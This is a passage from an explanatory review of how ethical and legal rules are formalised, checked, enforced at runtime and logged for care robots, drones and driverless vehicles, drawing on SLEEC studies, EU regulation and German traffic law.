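Feng and colleagues tested nine rule sets for systems that included a care robot, a drone that treats diseased trees and a monitor of drivers' attention. Eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist, a psychologist and several engineers, wrote the 233 rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts to write rules for the firefighting drone and a dressing robot, then added some rules of their own.

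| | Feng and colleagues: nine systems | Getir Yaman and colleagues: drone | Getir Yaman and colleagues: dressing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 233 | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicts | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies | 8 | 22 | 6 |
| Insufficiencies | 38 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | Not checked | Not checked |

The faults in the first column add up to 68, but the paper's abstract reports 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* later reports 40 for what appears to be the same collection of rules, so the totals are approximate.

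Getir Yaman and colleagues found far more conflicts and redundancies per rule. Their experts began by writing rules separately for the same small machine, so the rules often overlapped. The dressing robot's conflicts came mainly from people using different names for the same capability. The higher rate therefore does not mean that the experts wrote worse rules or that the team's tool is more sensitive. After the experts removed, merged and revised rules, 9 of the drone's 17 rules and 16 of the dressing robot's 21 remained.

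In the nine-system study, the people who wrote each rule set had already met to review it by hand, which probably explains why the tool found no vacuous conflicts. All 20 conflicts were situational, and each depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 facts about the surroundings that the system could look up. Reviewers can easily miss a problem that occurs only when, for instance, the patient is deaf and has also just fallen.

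Insufficiency was the most common fault in that study and appeared in every rule set. People seem better at noticing that two rules conflict than at noticing that a rule is missing. Their repairs fit this pattern, since 60% of the repairs added a rule and only 10% removed one.

The study also produced six false alarms, all about insufficiency. These arose because people had described a harm too broadly. To decide whether an alarm was real, they sometimes had to settle an ethical question, such as whether it is bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health.

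The people who wrote and judged the rules in the nine-system study also co-wrote the paper, but they did not develop the method. They estimated that using the tool from the start, without the manual review, would have saved at least ten hours. No control group tried to find the same faults without the tool, so it is unclear how much better the tool is than a second careful reading.

### A fall and a fire

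Calinescu and colleagues show how much can go wrong with just two rules. Their example is ALMI, the home-care robot that helps with cooking and responds to falls. With shorter names for the events, the rules are:

```
R2: when SmokeAlarm then CallForHelp within 2 minutes

R3: when PersonOnFloor then CallForHelp within 4 minutes
        unless (not userAgrees) then not CallForHelp within 4 minutes
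```

R2 deals with fire. R3 protects the autonomy of people who fall and don't want an ambulance. Suppose someone falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute *s*. R3 forbids a call until minute 4, and R2 requires one by minute *s* + 2. The robot has no permitted moment to call if

*s* + 2 ≤ 4, that is, if *s* ≤ 2.

| Alarm sounds | Call due by | R3 forbids a call until | Can the robot obey both rules? |
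|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | No |
| Minute 2 | Minute 4 | Minute 4 | No |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Minute 4 | Yes, by calling between minutes 4 and 5 |

The rules therefore clash if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. The paper's table of rules gives a four-minute ban, but its text mentions three minutes and describes a clash whenever the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. With a three-minute ban, the rules would clash only if the alarm sounded in the first minute after the fall. If it sounded later in the ban, R3 would delay the call, but the robot could still obey R2.

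R3 has another fault, which arises even when there is no fire. An unconscious person can't consent, so the robot treats them like someone who has refused, and R3 forbids it to call until four minutes have passed. Calinescu and colleagues classify this as over-restrictiveness, because the rule prevents the robot from getting help for someone who urgently needs it. The rule is arguably insufficient as well. Nothing requires the robot to call once the four minutes are over, so it could obey R3 and leave the person on the floor indefinitely.

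The repaired rule shortens the ban and limits it to people who respond:

```
R3': when PersonOnFloor then CallForHelp within 4 minutes
        unless ((not userAgrees) and userResponsive)
            then not CallForHelp within 1 minute
```

To follow this rule, the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using its sensors to detect a reply. If there is no reply, the exception does not apply and the robot must call within four minutes. The one-minute ban also resolves the conflict with R2 when the fall happens before the fire alarm, because the robot has two minutes to call after the alarm and the ban can block only one of them.

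The repair can still fail when the alarm comes before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, so the call is due by minute 2. At minute *f*, before the robot has called, the person falls and refuses help. R3' then forbids a call until minute *f* + 1. If the person falls at minute 0.5, the robot can still call between minutes 1.5 and 2. But if they fall at minute 1 or later, the ban lasts at least until the deadline, and the robot must break one of the rules.

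A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids the problem, but R2 allows it to wait. Calinescu and colleagues do say that ALMI's control software should let a smoke alarm override the ban, though this priority is missing from the rule itself. Writing it into the rule would make it visible to anyone who reviews the rules:

```
unless ((not userAgrees) and userResponsive and (not smokeAlarmOn))
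    then not CallForHelp within 1 minute
```

A fall during a fire alarm no longer starts a ban. The ban must still be short, because the robot checks these conditions when it detects the fall and cannot account for an alarm that sounds later. With both changes, R2 and R3' never conflict, whichever emergency comes first.

The rule still has a gap. A woman who has hit her head and mumbles unintelligibly counts as responsive, but she has not agreed to a call. The robot must wait a minute and then has no duty to act. Neither tool would detect this gap unless someone had listed it as a harm to look for.

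### A patient who changes their mind

Consent can also change while the machine is working. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* describes a body sensor network, in which wearable sensors send a patient's vital signs to a central hub that checks for emergencies. The patient can consent to full tracking or only to partial tracking, which excludes monitoring outdoors.

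The rules allow for both choices. When outdoor monitoring starts, the system must be tracking the patient within 300 seconds. When the system switches to partial tracking, it must not track the patient outdoors. The rules don't conflict if the patient chooses before going out. But if the patient restricts consent just after outdoor monitoring has started, one rule requires tracking and the other forbids it. LEGOS-SLEEC found this conflict and identified the two rules involved.

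The patient's decision did not settle the matter, because the engineer responsible for the system explained that switching off the physical sensors would compromise it and defeat its main purpose. After considering several alternatives, the engineer and two experts in software requirements agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it. They also removed the rule against tracking outdoors.

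This makes the rules consistent but may not respect the patient's choice, since someone who has refused outdoor tracking might reasonably expect it to stop. Anonymity may also be hard to achieve, because a system that sends help in an emergency has to identify who needs it. No patient took part in the negotiation, which the paper presents as a preliminary test of the method. It was useful as a test because it revealed during design that the system offered a choice its sensors could not implement.

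### Checking the design

SLEEC-TK can also check whether a robot's design obeys the rules, provided that engineers have drawn the design in RoboChart, a notation for the states of a robot's software and the events that move it from one state to another. A tool translates the diagram into the same kind of timed process as the rules. For each rule, the model checker then looks at every possible run of the design, ignores events that the rule does not mention, and checks whether the rule allows the remaining events.

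The ALMI design called for help too late because the robot took three minutes to abandon its errand and two more to get the person's agreement and call. If it dropped the errand immediately and still needed two minutes to get agreement, it would call in time. The original design would also fail the repaired rule, which has the same four-minute limit as R3.

Getir Yaman and colleagues found a less obvious failure in their dressing robot. If the robot abandons dressing, a rule gives it two minutes to agree with the user on another attempt. If they don't agree, it must call support, unless the user objects. Under SLEEC-TK's interpretation, this rule bans calling support during those two minutes. The design also required any call after a fall to go through within one minute. If the user fell and the robot then abandoned dressing, the robot could not satisfy both the ban and the one-minute limit.

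A domain expert judged the one-minute deadline too strict, and the researchers proposed relaxing it. The design would then pass the check, but someone lying on the floor might wait longer for help. Exempting falls from the two-minute wait seems better, since that wait is meant to allow another attempt at dressing. A counterexample shows that a design conflicts with a rule, but people have to decide which to change.

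The drone also failed a check. It must go home when its battery is low, unless a person is nearby and the air is very hot, in which case it must sound its alarm. The design let it fly home without checking again for people, so it could miss someone who had just arrived.

The drone's design broke one of the two rules that the researchers checked, and the dressing robot's broke one of five. They could not check the drone's other 7 rules or the dressing robot's other 11, because these referred to capabilities that the designs lacked. This is not surprising, since the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine extra capabilities. In a real project, however, someone would have to add the missing capabilities or change the rules. Calinescu and colleagues also say that if engineers can't find a design that satisfies the rules, cancelling the robot is a good outcome.

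### What is worth proving?

All these checks compare something with rules or purposes that people have already accepted. Dennis and Fisher reject the argument that a system is correct by construction if the people affected approve its values and the software applies them faithfully. Their counterexample is the smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire, although many people would have approved its values.

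The home treated having the lights on as a bad means to a good end because it tests for causes by checking whether one thing would still have happened without another. If the lights had stayed off, people could not have seen their way out, so they would not have left and would not be safe.

The developers could not at first agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of having the lights on. Electricity use would carry the value of −1 that the developers had given the lights, and the lights would be neutral. People need light to escape, but they don't need the home to consume electricity as such, so the bad effect is no longer a means to the good one. The total is still +9. Two descriptions of the same house, with the same harms and benefits, thus lead to opposite decisions in a fire, and a resident would probably not notice the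 difference on an approval form.

Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend proving two kinds of property. The first is that the software applies its ethical theory correctly, for instance by always choosing the option the theory ranks as least bad. Their proof about the ranking of Asimov's laws is an example. Such a proof does not require agreement about ethics, but software that correctly applies a bad theory will also pass.

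The other kind concerns whether the theory and values are right, which engineers test with specific scenarios. In one example, an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its principles, from most to least important, are not to harm people, animals, itself or property. It may have up to four places to land:

| Landing place | Principle at risk |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
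| Field with power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

The researchers checked the aircraft's choice of landing place for every combination of available places. They confirmed, for example, that it lands on the road only when no empty field is available. But the road and the field with power lines put the same principle at risk, so the ranking treats them as equal, although a pilot might strongly prefer the road. The check would reveal this only if someone had thought to state that preference as a property.

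The four faults fit this division fairly well. A tool can find conflicts and redundancies without anyone judging what is right, because they concern only how the rules relate to each other. Insufficiency and over-restrictiveness are more like the aircraft scenarios, since someone must first judge that an outcome is harmful or necessary. The most important discovery in the home-care example, that R3 leads the robot to abandon unconscious people, depended on such a judgement.

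Scenarios work best when people agree on the right answer. Everyone wants a smart home to evacuate people in a fire, but people disagree about many ethical dilemmas, and a proof can't settle those disagreements. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system which learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and raise an alert if the new values led to an unacceptable result. A resident could then change how the home balances comfort and cost, but the system would flag any change that stopped it from evacuating people.

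### What a proof leaves open

Getir Yaman and colleagues adapted their drone and dressing robot from the research literature. They checked designs rather than working machines, and applying the results to real machines depends on several assumptions.

The most obvious assumption is that events in the model match events in the world. A robot that cannot see a person behind a sofa can do nothing and still satisfy R3', like the smart home with a dead smoke detector. It may also mistake a man doing yoga for one who has fallen. Calinescu and colleagues list the mapping between such high-level concepts and a robot's low-level actions as an open problem.

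Timing causes similar difficulties. In the SLEEC language, the robot can look up any measure immediately, including whether the user agrees to a call. A real robot has to ask, wait for an answer and perhaps repeat the question to someone who is frightened or hard of hearing. The ALMI counterexample includes this delay only because the engineers put it into the model. The dressing robot's model assumes that a call to support goes through within a set time, but whether it does depends on the phone network.

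A model also has to be small enough to search, so engineers using SLEEC-TK must choose a finite range for numerical measures such as temperature. If they limit temperature to 0 to 35°C, the checker will never test an exception that applies above 35°C, but the result will look just as reassuring as if it had.

Engineers can narrow some of these gaps more easily than others. Tools can generate a robot's code directly from a checked RoboChart design, which reduces the risk of programming mistakes. Engineers can also measure how often the fall detector fails and how long calls take, and add realistic delays to the model. But a robot that learns or adapts after delivery may no longer match the checked design. Getir Yaman and colleagues accept that engineers cannot fully verify such a robot during development, and plan to extend their method to check its decisions while it operates.

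## How is a robot kept to its rules while it is working?

Checks before deployment are incomplete, so engineers can add software that monitors the robot while it works and changes its actions to keep them within the rules. They call this runtime enforcement.

An early example is the ethical governor, which roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented in 2009 for a simulated armed drone. The governor is a separate component between the software that chooses the drone's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the drone is about to fire, the governor checks the attack against encoded laws of war and the rules of the mission. It blocks the attack if any rule prohibits it or if no rule requires it. In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it could attack. The software counted the cemetery as a cultural site,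 which the laws of war protect, so the governor blocked the attack and reported the reason.

An armed robot has a simple fallback, which is to hold fire. A care robot often has no equivalent, because doing nothing may leave someone lying on the floor. The software that enforces its rules therefore has to start actions as well as stop them.

### Enforcing SLEEC rules on a care robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents software called SLEEC@run.time that can do both. The researchers designed it around the humanoid that supervises exercise and meals for patients with diabetes. It runs alongside the robot's own control program and repeats four steps:

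1. Monitor: it turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. A room counts as too warm from 26°C, for example.
2. Analyse: when a condition changes, it works out which rules and exceptions now apply.
3. Plan: it lists the actions that those rules require, with any delays or deadlines.
4. Execute: it passes the actions to the control program, which gives them priority over whatever it had planned.

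The rules are in a separate model, written as an abstract state machine, which is a list of instructions of the form "if this condition holds, set this value". The computer applies these instructions together at each step. The model can also specify that two actions, such as opening and closing the same door, exclude each other, so that engineers can search for rules that require both at once.

Because the model is separate, staff can replace it while the robot is running without changing the rest of the software. For example, a rehabilitation centre could tighten its privacy rules and have the robot follow them the same day.

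SLEEC@run.time checks the rules when conditions change, whereas the ethical governor checks each attack the drone proposes. If the care robot's own program opened a door for some unrelated reason, SLEEC@run.time would apparently intervene only if a rule listed the open door as a condition. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to anticipate what the robot might do on its own, as well as what might happen around it.

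### Nine rules and four experts

The researchers wrote nine rules for the robot. Three cover the start of a training session, two the training itself, and two mealtimes. The remaining two apply at any time and deal with requests for food and for personal data. For example, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they can't eat yet. If their glucose is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse.

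Four experts reviewed the rules in separate interviews, and the researchers revised them along the way. The experts found the rules generally clear and correct but disagreed about the one on personal data. Under that rule, the robot shares a patient's training or medical data on request. If the patient has not consented, or the person asking has no authority to see the data, the robot refuses and explains why.

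The researchers had listed this exception as serving the patient's autonomy. One expert argued that it reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought it preserves autonomy. The researchers agreed with the first expert and now list the exception under privacy. The remaining expert pointed out that the rule affects both the patient and the person asking, so the researchers also recorded whom each principle serves.

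The robot acts the same way on either view, but the reason for a rule matters when somebody revises the rule. Suppose a new law let doctors see the data without asking the patient. The centre could then drop the exception for doctors if it exists only to comply with the law, but would have a reason to keep it if it protects the patient's autonomy.

All four experts were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules, so they were well placed to judge whether the rules were well formed. Patients and nurses might have raised other problems. For example, under one rule that an expert suggested, the robot encourages a patient who complains of tiredness during exercise, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence. A nurse might have objected that tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar.

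### What 750 test cases show

The researchers generated 750 test cases, each with a random combination of conditions and a list of the actions that the rules require. The software ordered the right actions in every case.

The sensor readings were simulated. A test case might state that the patient was asleep, and the software treated this as true. The perfect score therefore shows that the software executed the rules correctly, but the tests did not measure how often the robot would recognise a sleeping patient or distinguish an exhausted patient from one who has finished the exercise.

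Nor can such a test reveal a badly written rule, because the researchers derived the expected actions from the rules themselves. The main mealtime rule, in simplified form, is:

```
when PatientNotReadyForMeal then RemindToEat
    unless asleep then WakeGently
    unless inREMSleep then LetSleep and InformNurse
    unless atRiskOfHypoglycaemia then AlertNurse
```

The software uses the chained reading of "unless", so it considers the risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) only when the patient is in REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most. If a patient at the same risk is awake, the robot passes the test by reminding them to eat, and nobody alerts the nurse.

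The rule for starting a session appears to contain a wording mistake. If the room is too warm and the patient values privacy, the robot asks whether it may keep the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. A robot that followed this literally would never ask. The researchers presumably meant "unless it has already asked", and their code may well be correct, but they published this wording after the expert review.

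On average, the robot received its instructions 76.1 milliseconds after a condition changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds, and processing and passing messages took the rest. The delay is trivial when a robot greets a patient but could matter when it moves an arm. In the example with the distance formula for industrial robots, 76 extra milliseconds of reaction time would add about 20 centimetres to the minimum distance between the person and the arm, because both keep moving. It therefore makes sense to leave emergency stops to the robot's low-level controls.

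The measured delay also excludes the time the robot needs to reach a stable state before it changes course. A robot carrying a tray of food, for instance, has to put the tray down before it can help someone.

The number of rules is unlikely to slow the robot much. In tests with artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but 40 short rules took only about 15 milliseconds.

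The researchers also demonstrated the software on ARI, a real humanoid robot, using only the exercise rule. ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user how to proceed when the rule required it. This version of the software does not implement time limits, so it could not enforce the rule's one-minute rest.

### Building the law into the planner

Waldner and colleagues apply rules earlier, while the robot is still comparing possible movements. In their simulation, a robot arm has to push a cube from one cell of a grid to the opposite one, and the direct route always crosses the forbidden middle cell.

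The planner receives a camera image and the arm's position, but not the cube's position. It uses a learned world model to predict the result of each possible push, and another small program estimates the cube's position from that prediction. The planner compares sequences of up to three pushes, carries out the first push of the best sequence, and plans again.

The law, written in defeasible deontic logic, also includes a checkpoint. Early in each run a sign turns yellow, and the arm must take the cube to a yellow cell. If the cube has stayed out of the middle until then, the sign turns green and the arm may push it through. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm must stop moving.

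Waldner and colleagues compared agents, versions of the planner that treat the law differently. Each agent completed 400 runs, covering 50 variations of each of eight tasks. A run counted as lawful only if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell.

| How the agent treats the law | Lawful runs | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | About 11% | 99.8% |
| Counts each breach as a cost | About 45% | 95.8% |
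| Rejects any push it predicts to be illegal | 64.7% | 66.2% |

The 45% covers only the ban on the middle cell. For the other two agents, measuring that ban alone changes the result by less than one percentage point.

The agent that obeyed the law reached the goal a third less often than the agent that ignored it. Much of this gap came from accidental breaches. If the arm pushed the cube into the middle by mistake, the sign turned red at the checkpoint and the arm could not finish the task. An obedient robot that made fewer mistakes would therefore complete more tasks.

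The agent that weighed breaches against progress treated each breach as equal to losing half a cell of progress. It crossed the middle whenever that moved the cube far enough toward the goal to outweigh the breach, much as a delivery driver might park illegally and accept the fine. Giving breaches more weight would presumably make the agent more law-abiding, but someone would have to decide how much progress justifies a breach.

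The obedient agent responded to the sign. When the cube was outside the middle, 7.4% of the agent's pushes moved it into the middle while the ban applied, compared with 53.5% when the sign was green.

Checking the law added little delay. Each legal verdict took 16.6 milliseconds. Planning the robot's movements took 12.5 seconds for every push, which is too slow for most work around people.

### When the robot misperceives the facts

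A rule about the middle cell is useful only if the robot can tell whether the cube is in it. Linking the words in a rule to sensor readings is called grounding, and grounding errors account for most of the obedient agent's breaches. When Waldner and colleagues gave the same agent the cube's true position instead of its own estimates, it obeyed the law in 93% of runs. Imperfect perception therefore lowered compliance by about 28 percentage points. The breaches in the remaining 7% of runs reflect other limits of the planner and the simulated environment.

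The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average. The cube is 9 centimetres wide and each cell 13.3, so a perfectly centred cube has only about 2 centimetres to spare on each side, and an average error is enough to put its edge over the line. In the worst 1% of pushes, the error was at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell.

Perception errors also made the robot correct violations that had not happened. The obedient agent concluded 129 times that the contrary-to-duty rule required it to push the cube out of the middle, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not there, and the arm abandoned its route unnecessarily. The figures for lawful runs do not count these needless corrections, so a robot could score well on obedience and still waste much of its time on them.

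In a care home, false repairs could do more harm than wasting time. If the dressing robot had to notify a carer whenever it had exposed an undressed user, more than half of its notifications at the same error rate would be about incidents that never happened, and the carers would probably stop reading them.

A safety margin helps a robot keep to its rules. When the agent treated the cube as 4 centimetres larger on every side, the share of lawful runs rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the agent reached the goal more often. But too large a margin can block the robot's path. If the whole cube must stay on the grid, a margin of more than about 4.3 centimetres would leave no legal way past the middle cell. Similarly, a generous margin around people in a crowded bedroom could leave a robot unable to reach the person it is supposed to help.

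Margins work for the cube because staying further from the middle always complies with the rule. The curtain rule has no equally safe choice, because a robot that treats every doubtful case as "undressed" protects privacy but refuses more requests from people who are fully dressed. When the facts are uncertain, it may be better for the robot to ask.

### What counts as entering the cell

A robot with perfect perception would still need an exact definition of "enter". Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs of all three agents under the four readings of the ban described earlier:

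| What must stay out of the middle cell | Agent that ignores the law | Agent that counts breaches as costs | Agent that rejects illegal pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cube's centre, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |
| The cube's centre, throughout | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| The whole cube, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| The whole cube, throughout | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |

The obedient agent scores highest under every reading, so the choice of reading does not affect the ranking if everyone uses the same one. The ranking can change if agents are scored under different readings. The agent that counts breaches as penalties scores 68.0% under the most lenient reading, while the obedient agent scores 65.5% under the strictest. A manufacturer free to choose its own reading could therefore make a robot that trades breaches for progress look more law-abiding than a competitor's robot that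 tries to avoid them.

The planner observes the cube only when it is at rest, so it can miss a corner crossing the line as the cube moves between two permitted positions. This helps explain why the obedient agent loses almost 18 points when the ban covers the whole cube throughout each push. A regulator who wants this stricter rule may therefore also have to require different sensing.

Waldner and colleagues rescored the runs but did not repeat them with agents that planned for each reading. An agent that planned for the most lenient reading might have cut closer to the middle and breached the ban more often than the 97.8% suggests.

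The researchers recommend that drafters include with each rule the method of measurement they had in mind. This may be difficult for legislators, because the researchers themselves did not notice how many readings were possible until they built the environment and tried to enforce the ban. A standards body could instead test draft rules on a few robots and add the definitions before the rules take effect.

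### Changing a rule in the middle of a task

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule after each run had started. At the third step they turned the sign white, and the new rule required the arm to return the cube to its starting cell whenever the sign was white.

In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the middle cell at that moment. In 112 of these, a green sign had allowed it to be there, and the change withdrew that permission, so the robot was in breach although it had done nothing wrong. The contrary-to-duty rule then specified what the robot should do, and in 114 of the 152 runs the arm had moved the cube to a lawful cell by the next step. The arm eventually returned the cube to the start in 329 of the 400 runs.

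The same problem could arise when staff replace the rules in SLEEC@run.time. Suppose a care home uploads a ban on robots in bedrooms after ten at night while the dressing robot is supporting someone who is halfway out of a chair. Leaving the room immediately would obey the new rule but might cause the person to fall. A new rule therefore needs a transitional instruction, such as "finish helping the person, then leave". The reported tests of SLEEC@run.time do not include a change of rules during a task.

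The EU's Machinery Regulation also prohibits the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation. A care home could probably still change when the robot greets people or whom it tells about their meals, but it could not raise the force limit on the robot's arm to dangerous levels. Many rules fall between these examples, including the bedroom ban, which looks like a privacy rule but can create a physical danger.

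### What a log has to record

When a robot breaks a rule, someone has to find out why before they can fix it. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift truck whose AI should brake for people but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time. Because the truck keeps no suitable record, neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out why it did not brake. The cause may have been a sensor that missed the colleague, poor training data, or some other fault in the AI.

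Waldner and colleagues' software logs each legal decision with the applicable rule, the facts used and the verdict. The researchers could attribute the 68 false repairs to perception by comparing this log with the cube's true position. This was easy because a simulator contains the true position of every object. In a real home, investigators would need sensor data from the time of the incident to judge whether the robot had its facts right.

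Suppose the dressing robot opens the curtains and exposes a user who is undressed and calm. To find the cause, an investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The version of the rule set, and the rule and exception that the robot applied | Whether the rule was wrong or out of date |
| The facts the rule relied on, with their time, certainty and any thresholds | What the robot took to be true, and how it defined "dressed" |
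| Sensor data from the same moment | Whether those facts were correct |
| The action the rules required, the plan the robot chose and the result it predicted | Whether the planner followed the rules |
| The commands sent to the motors and the movements that followed | Whether the hardware did what the planner ordered |

If the log shows that the robot knew the user was undressed and that its rules still required it to open the curtains, the rule is at fault. Perhaps somebody had uploaded an old version without the exception. If the log lists the user as dressed but the camera image shows the user undressed, the fault is in perception. If the rules required the robot to keep the curtains closed, but it pushed them aside to reach a wardrobe, the planner is at fault. Without these records, an observer could not tell the three faults apart, because in each case the robot opens the curtains while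 the user is undressed.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard format for such logs, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. The draft format has fields for sensor readings, camera images, sound, spoken or typed commands, the robot's replies, and the intended and actual movements of its motors. Another field holds a code for each decision, with an optional reason. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot's behaviour.

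The draft covers the sensor and motor records in the table well but has no dedicated field for the version of the rule set or the facts a rule relied on. Manufacturers could put these in the fields the draft leaves for their own use, but investigators would then have to learn each manufacturer's format. Every field in the operational records is optional except basic information such as the time, so a recorder could comply with the draft without storing the decision or the sensor readings, and would then be of little use after an incident.

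Winfield and colleagues suggest that a robot might save a camera image every ten seconds, or less often. An image taken nine seconds earlier may not show whether the user was dressed when the curtains opened. Saving an image whenever a rule applies would be better. The recorder also overwrites its oldest records when it is full, so the evidence may be gone by the time a resident tells her daughter what happened.

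If a robot breaks a rule against exposing an undressed user, the best evidence is a picture of the user undressed. Keeping such pictures for investigators creates a new risk to the privacy that the rule is meant to protect. The robot could instead save a silhouette or a depth image, and delete it after a few weeks unless someone reports an incident. This would make some investigations harder, but many residents would probably prefer it.

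From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require some of these records. Manufacturers must make it possible to log the versions of safety software uploaded to a machine, and to keep that log for five years after each upload. For machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the regulation also requires data on the decisions of software-based safety systems to be kept for one year. These duties concern safety, so they would cover the dressing robot's force limits but probably not its curtain rule.

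The AI Act would have added further duties. According to Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, the EU's Digital Omnibus of May 2026 removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add replacement rules to the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani say the regulation currently has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. This seems right for matters such as bias and the quality of training data, but less so for record-keeping, because the regulation already includes a duty to keep data on safety decisions.

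The forklift driver might still learn nothing from those records. The regulation requires them only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It does not give the driver, the safety representative or a resident's family a right to see them. A care home that wants to investigate its robot's mistakes would be wise to secure access to the records in the purchase contract.

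## How have traffic laws been turned into specifications for driverless vehicles?

Engineers have made more progress turning existing rules into specifications for driverless vehicles than for other robots. Every country already has a written code for drivers, and much of it concerns speeds, distances and positions that sensors can measure. Researchers can test their formulas on recordings of human traffic, but nobody has similar recordings of frail people being helped to dress. Many driverless vehicles are also already in service. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

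Traffic law is still written for people, though, and it often leaves the exact number to the driver's judgement.

### The safe distance, from text to formula

Section 4 of the German road traffic regulations (the *Straßenverkehrsordnung*, or StVO) requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. It gives no figure for ordinary cars. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the 1968 treaty behind many national codes, does not clearly define a safe distance either.

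An engineer can get from the text to a number by comparing two stopping distances. Suppose both cars travel at speed *v*. The car behind takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at *a*, while the car ahead brakes at *b*. The smallest gap that avoids a collision is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) − *v*²/(2*b*)

The first term is the distance the following car covers before its brakes act. The other two are the distances the cars need to stop once they are braking. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the result depends heavily on the road surface:

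| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Braking of the following car | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Braking of the car ahead | 10 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Reaction distance | 9 m | 9 m |
| Braking distance of the following car | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |
| Braking distance of the car ahead | 45 m | 90 m |
| **Minimum gap** | **about 20 m** | **about 32 m** |

The law is the same in both columns, but it requires 50% more distance in the rain. The curtain rule needed an "unless" clause for each new context, whereas here one formula covers dry roads, wet roads and ice because the context changes the numbers put into it. But the car has to estimate its grip and assume how hard the car ahead could brake, which no sensor can measure in advance.

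The formula works only if the car behind brakes no harder than the car ahead. If the two dry-road figures are swapped, so that the follower brakes at 10 m/s² and the leader at 8, the formula gives −2.25 metres, as if the cars could overlap. But the leader starts to slow down 0.3 seconds before the follower, and the gap shrinks by 1.8 metres before the follower, braking harder, slows to the leader's speed. A correct checker has to treat such cases separately. Rizaldi and his colleagues therefore proved their checker correct with a proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

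A proved formula for following distance can allow a gap that is a finable offence in Germany. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h, which is 54 metres at 108 km/h. Above 80 km/h, fines start when the gap falls below half of that distance, or 27 metres at 108 km/h. At that speed on a dry road, the formula can allow a driverless car to follow at 20 metres because it reacts quickly, but the schedule of fines makes no allowance for quick reactions. With a human reaction time of one second, the formula gives about 41 metres, much closer to the 54 metres drivers learn.

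Section 4 also contains a rule that an engineer can copy into a specification almost word for word. Lorries over 3.5 tonnes must keep at least 50 metres from the vehicle ahead when they drive faster than 50 km/h on a motorway.

### A stop sign in metric temporal logic

A safe distance is a condition that a car should meet at every moment, but many traffic rules concern the order and timing of events. For these, researchers often use metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Some versions also have operators that refer to the past. At a stop sign, a driver must stop and then give way. The first half of the rule could read:

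□(*crosses line* → ◆[0,5] ■[0,1] *standing at line*)

Here ◆[0,5] means "at some moment in the last five seconds", and ■[0,1] means "throughout the second before that moment". The car must therefore have stood at the stop line for a full second shortly before crossing it. A car breaks the rule if it rolls across at walking pace, or if it stopped only once, in a queue 20 metres back.

The German regulations require the driver to stop but do not specify the one second or the five seconds. Someone has to choose both durations, and also has to set the speed below which a vehicle counts as standing, because a speed sensor rarely reads exactly zero.

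The duty to give way is harder to formalise. Under section 8 of the StVO, a driver who has to wait may go only if this neither endangers nor substantially obstructs anyone with priority. One possible formula is:

□(*enters junction* ∧ *other car has priority* → □[0,3] ¬*other car brakes hard*)

The right-of-way rule requires that no vehicle with priority has to brake hard in the three seconds after the car enters. Software can easily check this in a recording, which shows what happened next. A car waiting at the line has to predict it, and may break the rule despite a reasonable prediction because the other driver was speeding.

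Engineers can also deliberately specify less than the law requires. In February 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because a driver-assistance feature let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 9 km/h when it detected nobody nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) nevertheless treated the feature as a safety defect, and Tesla disabled it.

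### From three rules to a hundred

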